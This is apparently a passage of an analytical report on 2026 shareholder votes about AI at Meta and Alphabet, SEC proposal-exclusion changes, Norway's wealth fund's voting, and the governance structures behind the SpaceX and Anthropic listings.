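| Training data, Meta | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |
| Training data, Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% | 31% |
| Misinformation, Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% | 24% |
| Climate and data centers, Meta | 6.9% | 18% | 22% |
| Climate and data centers, Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% | 19% |
| Chatbot conversations, Meta | 6.6% | 17% | 21% |

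*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes all the ten-vote shares from its calculation, including those of insiders other than Page and Brin. That raises estimated support to 96 percent for the one-vote-per-share proposal and 38 percent for the training-data report. These estimates could be too high because they assume that all those insiders voted with the board.

When the founders' votes are excluded, support for much the same climate proposal is about 20 percent at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. The unadjusted figures are about 7 percent at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders hold ten-vote shares, and 18.4 percent at Amazon, which has no such shares.

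It doesn't rescue the AI proposals, though. About two thirds of the independent votes went against even the most popular one.

### Bad proposals or indifferent investors

Low support could mean that the proposals were badly drafted, or that investors don't much care about the subject.

Drafting probably explains some of the worst results. SHARE filed the audit-committee proposal for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, and it won only about one independent vote in ten. Alphabet had created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and its audit committee already met 13 times a year, so an investor who wanted more oversight of AI could reasonably think SHARE had picked the wrong committee. Glass Lewis suggests that investors worried about overloading audit committees and are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proponent identifies a clear problem and a sensible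 solution.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits this proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote. That is doubtful, because Alphabet created the committee about two months before the deadline for proposals. Private pressure may have come earlier, but the analysis gives no evidence of it.

Shopify's board complained most bluntly about drafting. SHARE, again acting for the church's pension plan, had asked the company to respect human rights and follow international standards when it uses AI. The board called this a "generic AI policy template" and a "solution in search of a problem", as BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reported. SHARE estimates that 26.7 percent of independent shareholders voted for the proposal, far more than supported its narrower request at Alphabet. The estimate comes from the proponent, but if it is roughly right,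 a generic request can still win considerable support.

The sponsor's politics seem to matter less than what the proposal asks for. At Alphabet, the National Legal and Policy Center's training-data proposal got more than 12 percent of the vote, the most of any AI proposal at the company. Two other proposals from conservative groups there, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, each got about 0.2 percent.

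There is also evidence that outside shareholders are indifferent to the AI proposals. They are willing to defy the board on other matters. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that 87 percent of independent votes at Meta favored an annual vote on pay. At Alphabet, most votes from shares other than the ten-vote class opposed the executive pay program. Many of the same investors then voted against a report on training data, which would have cost the company little. That proposal came to a vote twice in two years, and support stayed flat.

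A general fall in support for environmental and social proposals explains only part of the decline. Mishra reports that average support for all such proposals at US companies fell from 15.5 percent in 2024 to 10.6 percent in 2025, a smaller drop than for AI proposals at the three companies. When he excludes proposals from opponents of ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing, average support rose slightly in 2026, from 14.3 to 15.2 percent, while support for AI proposals kept falling.

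But investors can vote against a proposal for reasons other than indifference. Mishra suggests that some think companies already disclose enough and others fear political retaliation. Zepralka and colleagues point to SEC guidance from February 2025 that made it riskier for large investors to press management. Investors with large stakes can use a short disclosure form only if they aren't trying to influence control of the company, and the guidance cast doubt on whether those that engage with management still qualify. Zepralka and colleagues say that many passive investors changed how they engage, and that voting may change too. The timing fits the fall in support between 2024 and 2025, but a change in the mix of proposals could also explain it.

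Bad drafting seems to explain the results at the bottom of the table well, but not those at the top. It is also too strong to call independent shareholders indifferent to the top proposals, since nearly a third of their votes at each company supported the training-data report. Proposals on political spending, the most popular environmental or social topic of 2026, averaged 27.5 percent support across the market. The comparison is rough because most of those companies have no controlling founder whose votes would be removed from the count. Still, a plain request for information about AI can apparently get about as much support as any other social proposal, though not enough to pass.

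Shareholders could run a better test by requesting that a company report on how it follows its own safety framework. They would be asking for information rather than a new committee, and the company could not easily call the standard a generic template because it wrote the framework itself.

### Meta's child-safety settlement

A low vote doesn't show that the underlying risk is small. Meta's 2026 ballot included a proposal requesting a report on tying executive pay to child-safety improvements. It won 3.4 percent of the vote, or 11 percent without Zuckerberg's votes, which was less than any of the AI proposals at Meta. In August 2026, about three months after the meeting, Meta reached a child-safety settlement.

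This is some evidence that shareholders can raise a real liability and have the board and most other investors dismiss it. But it doesn't prove that adopting the proposal would have helped. A settlement reached in August almost certainly concerns conduct from before the May meeting, and a report on pay might not have changed that conduct even if it had come years earlier. Companies also settle claims without accepting that they are true. Investors who voted no may have known about the danger but thought executive pay was the wrong way to deal with it.

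The case is also an imperfect guide to AI safety. Lawsuits over harm to children can alert investors to a problem while there is still time to respond, but the worst AI accidents might happen without any earlier lawsuits.

### Exclusions and the 2027 season

Some proposals never reach a vote because the company excludes them. The SEC's staff stopped judging most exclusions in November 2025, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the extensive guidance it had already published, according to Zepralka and colleagues.

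A company could still get a "no objection" letter, and only had to state, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, according to Mondaq's *Division Of Corporation Finance Discontinues Responses To No Action Letter Requests* (2026). The staff did not check whether the statement was right. The law firm A&O Shearman compares this to a rubber stamp in *Filling The Void* (2026). When Zepralka and colleagues did their count, companies had filed about 191 notices, and 83 percent had received such a letter.

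Neither law firm found that companies in general became much more aggressive. Meta did not try to exclude anything in 2026, and Alphabet filed one notice, as it had the year before. Amazon was different:

| Amazon's exclusion requests | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or notices filed | 12 | 7 |
| SEC staff agreed with Amazon | 5 | No review |
| Proponent withdrew | 3 | Not reported |
| Reached the ballot anyway | 4 | 0 |

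In 2025, four of the nine proposals that proponents did not withdraw reached the ballot. At the same rate, about three of the seven in 2026 would have reached it under the old system. The numbers are small, and Amazon may have chosen which proposals to target more carefully in 2026, but Glass Lewis also thinks the absence of SEC review had a significant effect on Amazon's ballot.

Some investors responded by campaigning against Amazon's directors. PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* reproduces their argument that the board's nominating and governance committee was mainly responsible for the omissions, and that its members were the three longest-serving independent directors. Shareholders still elected all 11 nominees.

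Some proponents had more success by suing. A&O Shearman counted six lawsuits over excluded proposals in the 2026 season, of which three settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor and one ended in the proponent's favor. AT&T settled with the New York City pension funds by agreeing to put their proposal on the ballot.

National Law Review's *SEC Staff Updates Policies on Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that companies won't get even the automatic letters for 2027, though they must still file a notice when they exclude a proposal. This probably changes little in practice, since the letters never involved a real review. A proponent who disagrees with an exclusion will again have to negotiate, sue or campaign against directors.

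It is less clear whether the SEC could abolish the proposal rule itself in time for the 2027 meetings. James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate who opposes abolition, warns in *Lobby Day* (2026) that a final vote could come before the season. A&O Shearman thinks the change is unlikely to affect the 2027 season. Both could be right if the SEC votes before the season but delays the change until after it. McRitchie wants the current rule to cover proposals that shareholders have already submitted, which would resolve the question for most of them.

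Under the current rule, proposals for the next Meta and Alphabet meetings are due in the second half of December 2026, and the companies will probably publish their ballots in April. The training-data proposals may not return. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that Alphabet's version won enough support to come back, but shareholders had already voted on it twice, so it needed 15 percent to avoid exclusion for low support. It got about 12 percent at Alphabet and 10 percent at Meta.

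The founders' votes count toward the threshold for resubmitting a proposal. To reach 15 percent, a proposal needs about 38 percent of the independent votes at Alphabet and about 48 percent at Meta. After a third vote, the threshold is 25 percent, which requires about 80 percent of the independent votes at Meta. Proposals for one vote per share can reach that level, but no AI proposal has come close. A founder-controlled company can therefore exclude an AI proposal that won a third of the independent votes, while Amazon's climate proposal, with less independent support, remains eligible for 2027.

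National Law Review expects more "zero-slate" campaigns if the rule disappears, in which an investor sends out its own voting materials supporting a proposal without nominating directors. At Meta, even a fund that could pay for such a campaign would still need Zuckerberg's votes to win.

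## Norway's votes at technology companies

Norway's fund voted against six of the nine AI-related proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2026, including the one that received the most support at each company. It voted for the other three against the advice of both boards. NBIM, the fund's manager, publishes these votes and its reasons for them, so outsiders can compare them with its own rules.

### How the fund decides

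According to Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM) *Responsible investment 2025*, the fund's objective is the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk, and NBIM must manage the fund responsibly within that objective. NBIM therefore justifies its votes on financial grounds, even when the subject is human rights.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) publishes expectations for how boards should handle subjects such as climate change, and global voting guidelines that set out how it will vote. It examined responsible AI in detail in 2023, as it recounts in *Long-term ownership in a changing world*. Its published view is that boards should take responsibility for AI, and that companies should be open about how they use it and manage the risks soundly.

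Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) treats most AI proposals as sustainability proposals. The reasons it published with its voting record for the Alphabet votes set out the tests it applies. The subject must be a material risk or an important issue for the industry. The company must have "significant gaps" in how it manages or reports that risk, and NBIM may give it credit for improving. The request must be reasonable, so NBIM won't support a proposal that appears to "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods", or one with unrealistic deadlines.

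NBIM can therefore decline to support a proposal that agrees with its expectations. Eivind Fliflet, who led the environmental team in NBIM's active ownership department, acknowledged to Reuters in 2024 that detailed analysis often led NBIM to withhold support from proposals that raised important topics in language close to its own, according to TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions*.

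These tests favor requests for disclosure. A request that an AI developer report on how it follows its own safety framework would probably not count as too prescriptive, but it would still fail the tests if NBIM thought the company's existing reports were good enough. A proposal to pause training would almost certainly count as imposing a strategy.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) announces its votes five days before each meeting "where practicable" and explains votes against the board, according to *Our voting*. It also gives reasons for many of its votes against sustainability proposals, even when it agrees with the board. These reasons are standard passages from the guidelines and contain nothing about the particular company. NBIM says in a disclaimer that it does not intend to influence other shareholders, though they can read its decisions before they vote.

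### The votes at Meta and Alphabet

Meta held its annual meeting on 27 May 2026 and Alphabet on 5 June. The table shows NBIM's votes alongside the overall results, which include the founders' votes.

| Company | Request | NBIM's vote | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI training data | Against | 12.3% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of AI training data | Against | 10.2% |
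| Alphabet | Assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on emissions goals and data centers | Against | 7.4% |
| Meta | Report on climate commitments and data centers | Against | 6.9% |
| Meta | Assessment of how it uses chatbot conversations | For | 6.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on risks to customer data, including government use | For | 6.0% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% |
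| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | Against | 1.5% |

NBIM explained each of its six votes against by saying that the company did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. It did not reject any of the proposals as too prescriptive.

Some of the votes by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) are easy to accept. Alphabet had created a Risk and Compliance Committee the previous autumn, so it made sense to oppose a change to the audit committee's charter. The votes on two data proposals at Meta are harder to reconcile. One asked about the outside data Meta uses to build AI, and the other about the conversations it collects from chatbot users. NBIM saw no significant gap in the first area but supported the second proposal, under a guideline for companies whose disclosure does not meet its needs. There may well be a good reason for the difference,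 since Meta might report more about training data than about chatbots, but NBIM's standard wording doesn't give one.

The proponents of the customer-data proposal at Alphabet wanted a report on how weak oversight could let governments use Google's cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, according to Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the campaign, wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its tools and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

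More than 40 investors backed the campaign, but together they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares directly. Norway's stake was worth more than twenty times as much. Even with the fund's support, the proposal won about 13 percent of the votes that the founders don't control, assuming all shareholders voted.

NBIM backed four other proposals at Meta, bringing its total to five out of ten. One would have given every share one vote, and another would have made Meta publish voting results by share class. The other two asked for reports, one on human-rights due diligence and one on antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms. NBIM also supported a one-vote-per-share proposal at Alphabet. The one-vote-per-share proposals would have passed at both companies without the founders' votes.

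On two other questions at Meta, NBIM sided with the board and gave no reason. It opposed a report on tying executives' pay to child safety. It also opposed an annual vote on executive pay, which most outside shareholders supported.

**Directors.** NBIM withheld its vote from one Meta director, John Elkann, who chairs the carmaker Stellantis and runs the investment company Exor. The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* (2026) attributes this to Elkann attending only about 70 percent of board meetings in 2025. But NBIM voted for fellow director Dana White, whose attendance was the same. NBIM's stated reason also covers the time a chairperson needs for the job, so Elkann's other positions probably explain the different vote. Zuckerberg held enough votes that the fund could not have removed Elkann.

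Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) voted for every other director at the two companies. So it did not use director elections to express any concern about AI oversight, although it thought both companies disclosed too little about some AI risks. The directors it supported included Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chairman and chief executive of Meta. NBIM had opposed Satya Nadella at an earlier Microsoft meeting because he held both jobs. Its guidelines allow an exception for founders, but only for "a limited period", and Zuckerberg has been chairman since 2012.

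The fund holds 1.2 percent of Meta's shares but 0.5 percent of the votes, or roughly 28 million. If it voted them all, it supplied about one in twelve votes for the chatbot proposal, and support without them would have been about 6.0 percent instead of 6.6 percent.

The Next Web suggests that NBIM matters more than this because other institutions often follow its lead. The AI votes give little sign of that. The three proposals that NBIM supported all failed, with an average of 7.3 percent of the vote, even though it is one of the largest shareholders. The six that it opposed averaged 7.0 percent. However, the proposals differed in other ways, and the three might have done worse without NBIM's support.

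### Palantir and Tesla

Palantir sells data-analysis software to government customers including the Pentagon, US immigration agencies and Israel's military. NBIM backed all three shareholder proposals at the company, on human-rights due diligence, human-rights impacts and political contributions, according to a Bloomberg report published by ThePrint, *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review at software developing firm* (2026).

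The Congregation of the Sisters of St Joseph of Peace, an order of Catholic nuns, filed the central proposal, asking Palantir to assess harms connected to its products and publish the assessment. According to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir*, the sisters pointed to an 84 percent rise in US immigration detentions and to record deaths in custody since the start of 2025. Palantir defends its government work as lawful and necessary.

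The proposals had little chance at the meeting on 3 June because three of Palantir's founders control the company. Norway's fund held 1.22 percent of the shares and 0.89 percent of the votes at the end of 2025. Other investors, including the Dutch pension fund ABP, had already sold their shares.

Bloomberg took the Palantir votes as a sign that the fund is becoming more political under pressure from the Norwegian public. It contrasted them with 2025, when NBIM voted with boards on 94 percent of all resolutions. But that figure is a poor comparison because it includes thousands of routine votes on directors and auditors.

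Comparing environmental and social proposals is more useful. On a rough count, NBIM backed eight of the 19 at Meta, Alphabet and Palantir in 2026, or 42 percent. In 2025, it backed 23 percent of sustainability proposals across all companies. But without Palantir, the 2026 figure falls to five out of 16, or 31 percent, the same as NBIM's average in the first half of 2024. Most of the evidence that the fund's behavior has changed therefore comes from Palantir, a controversial company.

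IPE (2026) reported that NBIM backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024. Most of the drop appears to have come from having fewer proposals to vote on. If NBIM had supported 31 percent of them in 2025, as it did in 2024, it would have backed about 98.

NBIM is more willing to vote against boards on pay. In June it voted against Alphabet's executive pay and its employee stock plan. It also opposed Elon Musk's pay at Tesla in 2018, 2024 and 2025, and said it would do so again in an advisory vote at the meeting on 3 December 2026, according to The News International's *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again* (2026). The package, which shareholders approved in 2025 with more than 75 percent of the vote, could give Musk up to $1 trillion in shares over ten years.

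NBIM wants companies to be open about total pay and to have a business reason for every benefit. It can apply these rules at any company without judging how dangerous a product is. A vote on AI risk requires much more knowledge of the company, which may be one reason NBIM defers to boards more often on AI than on pay.

### The NRK review

NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, reviewed the fund's votes since 2013 on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies. According to Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, NRK concluded that the fund had repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match its own expectations, especially when the board opposed them. Some of these proposals were requests for information about the ethics and risks of AI. Others concerned social media's effect on minors, political advertising and lobbying.

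NRK found that NBIM supported 89.8 percent of boards' proposals and opposed 54.6 percent of shareholders' proposals, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). NRK counted more than 400 votes against proposals on climate, privacy and children's safety online. At Apple and Google, for example, NBIM opposed a request for more openness about child safety.

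Some of these figures are less damning than they look. The 400 votes cover more than a decade, and they mean little without knowing how many similar proposals the fund supported. NBIM and the boards tended to reject the same proposals, but this is unsurprising because boards oppose nearly every shareholder proposal. In 2026, the boards of Meta and Alphabet recommended votes against all 20 shareholder proposals.

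A proposal can also match NBIM's expectations and still be a bad one, for example if it requests information the company already publishes or a report on a minor part of a serious problem.

But NBIM doesn't really dispute the pattern NRK found, since Fliflet described the same thing in 2024. The 2026 votes on training data are further examples. NBIM says it wants openness about AI, but it twice opposed a request for a report on how the company oversees the data it uses to build AI. Whether those votes were right depends on whether NBIM correctly judged that neither company had a significant gap, and no one can check that from the published reasons.

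### Whether dialogue does the work

NBIM replied to NRK that a minority shareholder should not manage companies in detail and that NBIM exerts influence through dialogue. Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, said that boards know their companies best, that some proposals are too detailed or serve particular interest groups, and that NBIM considers what the company is already doing.

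This objection has some merit. NBIM owns shares in thousands of companies and cannot know each of them as well as its board does, and some proposals do come from groups whose main aim is political. But a vote for a report on AI supports a request, so it wouldn't put NBIM in charge of anything. The objection about detail also doesn't match the reason NBIM gave in 2026 for rejecting all six AI proposals, which was the lack of a significant gap. Ihenacho's point about what companies already do is much closer to that reason.

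The claim about dialogue is harder to test because NBIM's counts of its meetings and topics do not show whether any company changed how it handles AI as a result. AI was not among the three sustainability and governance topics that NBIM raised most often with companies in the first half of 2026. In the preface to its report on 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) describes AI as a tool that helps its own staff analyze risks and evaluate their engagement with companies. This does not show whether the engagement made AI developers safer.

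An outsider could credit dialogue with a result only after learning what NBIM asked a company to do, when it asked, and what the company did afterwards. Even then, the company might have made the change without being asked. Alphabet's new risk committee, for example, could have resulted from private pressure or from the company's own plans.

NBIM's votes offer some indirect and discouraging evidence about its private talks with companies. Under its guidelines, NBIM considers supporting a request for disclosure when the company's existing disclosure does not meet its needs as an investor. It supported three such requests about AI at Meta and Alphabet. So either NBIM had raised these subjects privately and had not got enough information, or it had not raised them at two of its largest holdings. Talks may have been under way, with the votes meant to speed them up, but then NBIM was using votes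 to support dialogue, which is what its critics want.

The same dispute has a longer history on climate. Framtiden i våre hender, a Norwegian environmental group, examined 23 priority votes at 12 oil and gas companies in 2025 and found that NBIM had opposed management in only three. NBIM answered that voting is one of many tools and that it holds direct, intensive talks with the largest emitters, according to Boursorama's *Selon une ONG, le fonds souverain norvégien n'est pas à la hauteur* (2026). The group has a cause to promote, and it chose which votes counted as priorities. But NBIM's answer, like its answer on AI, doesn't show that the talks changed anything.

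NBIM could argue that publicity would spoil the talks, and a fund can lose access by opposing a company publicly. Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, interviewed Musk for his podcast in 2024, but Musk later refused another invitation, citing the fund's opposition to his pay. NBIM still decided to keep voting against the pay package, so it evidently puts some principles ahead of a good relationship with a chief executive.

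Digi.no's commentary makes the related point that dialogue and voting belong to the same process. An investor can explain what it wants through dialogue and show how serious it is by voting. A board has less reason to concede anything if it knows that NBIM will vote with it regardless of their private talks. NBIM is not that predictable, as its votes at Meta and Palantir show, but a company reading its record on AI could reasonably expect its support more often than not.

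The political argument for NBIM's caution is probably stronger than the argument about detail. Tom Staahle, a member of parliament for the right-wing Progress Party, says that politicians should not interfere in individual investment decisions. If NBIM began voting on AI according to the Norwegian government's views, American companies and officials could treat it as an arm of a foreign state. Mímir Kristjánsson of the left-wing Red Party replies that every such vote is political. He is right that a vote against a proposal also has political effects, but it usually attracts less attention abroad, and a fund that depends on access to American markets has reason to avoid that attention.

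NBIM could answer much of the criticism without changing its votes. The figures for 2025 imply that it voted on only about 320 sustainability proposals, out of roughly 110,000 resolutions. It could write a few sentences on each proposal, naming the company's existing policy and explaining why it was or wasn't enough. For AI proposals, it could also publish what it had privately asked the company for and what the company did, perhaps a year or two later.

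## The SpaceX and Anthropic listings

Officials who oversee American public pension funds wrote to SpaceX, the owner of xAI, before it listed in June 2026, and to Anthropic before it listed in November. They asked SpaceX for ordinary shareholder rights, and one asked Anthropic to postpone its listing. Both companies went ahead with their listings, and Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes on most matters.

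### What investors can do at a private developer

A large investor in a private company might negotiate rights beyond the few that the law gives every shareholder, such as regular financial reports, the option to buy into the next funding round, or a seat on the board. A pension fund that invested through a private fund usually has none of these rights in its own name.

At OpenAI, even a very large stake brings little control. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company since a restructuring in October 2025. It appoints the directors and can remove them at any time. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the company at the restructuring and the foundation owned about 26 percent, but Microsoft did not get the power to choose the board. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a model's release.

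The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before they let the restructuring proceed. In October 2026, prosecutors from eight states sued the company, alleging that it had concealed risks and used inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah. An American state probably has more influence over OpenAI through its attorney general than through its pension fund.

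Investors without votes can still have influence if the company needs their money. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and how most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute was apparently about trust rather than the safety of a product, but a board that wanted to halt a model could face the same pressure.

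Anthropic's investors had slightly more formal power while the company was private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that holders of voting preferred shares elected one of seven directors. A separate agreement with investors probably gave that director further powers, but Anthropic has not published the agreement.

Private investors can't easily sell, either. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that any sale of its stock without the board's approval was void. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), some people, and perhaps some institutions, may have wrongly believed they owned Anthropic shares. An investor unhappy with the company's approach to safety had little influence over it and needed the board's approval to sell.

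### The letter to SpaceX

On 14 May 2026, about a month before SpaceX listed, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and CalPERS chief executive Marcie Frost wrote to the company's executives. The funds they represent manage more than $1 trillion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026).

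The officials relied on press reports about a confidential draft of SpaceX's prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells shares. According to those reports, Elon Musk would keep super-voting shares with no expiry date and could in effect veto his own dismissal as chief executive. He would also be chair and chief technology officer. Shareholders with a claim against the company would have to use private arbitration instead of the courts.

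The letter asked for four main changes:

- one vote per share, or a date on which the super-voting shares lose their extra votes
- a board with a majority of independent directors and a chair who is not the chief executive
- no mandatory arbitration
- an independent committee to review deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies

The officials also asked for a meeting. SpaceX does not appear to have answered publicly. It raised $75 billion in June, which rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters bought their extra shares, so the objections evidently didn't deter buyers. Some of the final terms may differ from the draft that the officials criticized.

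None of the four requests was about AI. This is defensible, because a fund needs some basic rights before it can press a company on anything else. But SpaceX could have granted all four without changing how xAI tests its models.

The problem is worse because SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which passed two laws in 2025 that let companies restrict shareholders' rights. One lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a set fraction of its shares, up to 3 percent. At SpaceX, 3 percent would be 60 times the stake that Norway's fund held at the end of June.

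The other law covers shareholder proposals. A listed company that has its headquarters in Texas, or lists on a Texas exchange, can require a proponent to:

- own at least $1 million of its voting shares, or 3 percent of them
- hold them for six months before the meeting and until it ends
- solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes

A large public fund can easily hold $1 million of stock, but that requirement is 500 times the lowest federal threshold of $2,000 and would exclude many of the small investors who file proposals. The solicitation rule would burden large funds too, because they would have to pay for a campaign. If Musk holds more than a third of the votes, nobody can reach 67 percent without soliciting him.

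These thresholds will matter more if the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8 and leaves proposals to state law and companies' own rules.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, created five classes of shares. The table draws on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and a summary by Financial Express.

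| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and also the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
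| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders use Class F stock to decide nearly everything that shareholders vote on, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that stock. Together they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options, or roughly 9 percent of the company. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

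The one exception is that if no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the other shareholders could decide the result. This can happen only if a founder abstains or leaves, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority.

Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining at the company. Shareholders still could not replace the board quickly, because directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

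Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial interest in the company a say over its board, as it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. One of the trust's five seats is vacant. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor the other shareholders elect them.

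The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control this committee. Anthropic has already used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on it.

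A dispute over the seventh seat could therefore split the board three to three. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, according to loops. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the company watered down the trust's authority, as reported in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

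Anthropic's management could hold back a dangerous model, and the board could order it to. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can take the slower route of replacing directors who refuse to act. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, so it may have some veto. The trust agreement might settle the point, but it is not public.

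Ordinary shareholders can't stop a company from releasing a model, but Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. Shareholders can also sue if directors fail to balance the interests the law requires them to consider. At a listed company, the plaintiffs need only 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, $2 million was about 20,600 shares, which many public funds could soon own. Winning would be much harder than meeting this threshold, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved.

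### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

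Levine used this argument against the listing in a letter to Amodei on 14 October. He wrote that prudence should apply to the timing of the share sale as well as the pace of AI development. He wanted Anthropic to address "these unprecedented risks" before selling shares (quoted in CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO, CNBC reports*).

It isn't clear that a pause would have made AI safer. A company can keep developing models while its share sale is postponed, and Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars privately. A pause would also have delayed the regular public disclosures that a listed company must make to its investors. The better argument for Levine's request is that a company seeking tens of billions of dollars has much more reason to answer questions before the sale than after it.

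Anthropic seems to have contacted Levine within days, according to a post on X relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The article reported no outcome. After the prospectus appeared, Levine renewed his warning with more emphasis on shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*.

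SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the underwriter Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale and urged prospective investors to be cautious. More than 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless for trying to be first to build AI that can improve itself while the company itself warns of the danger, according to UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*.

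Six state officials sent a more useful letter in November. They asked who can halt a model, and what delays of 6, 12 and 24 months would cost. An investor needs the first answer to judge whether the company's promises are credible, and the second would show how strong the temptation to break them is. The two longer delays match the "extra year or two" in Amodei's essay.

A rough calculation illustrates the possible cost of a delay. Suppose a delay pushes back all of Anthropic's future profits by the same amount of time, and investors discount those profits at 10 percent a year. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting stock options and similar awards. The last column reuses the earlier example in which an AI accident costs Norway's fund $160 billion, and assumes that the fund owns 1 percent of Anthropic.

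| Delay | Cost to Anthropic's owners | Cost to a 1% owner | Fall in accident risk needed to justify it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $81 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.5 |
| 12 months | $159 billion | $1.6 billion | 1.0 |
| 24 months | $304 billion | $3.0 billion | 1.9 |

The table probably overstates the cost of holding back one model, because Anthropic would keep earning money from its existing ones. But the table also leaves out customers who move to a rival and bills that fall due during the delay. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, so a long delay by Anthropic alone could cost far more than the table suggests. The company knows these figures much better than any pension fund, so the officials were right to ask for them.

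Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, above the range it had expected, and closed the day at $97.17. The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement brought in another $26 billion. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

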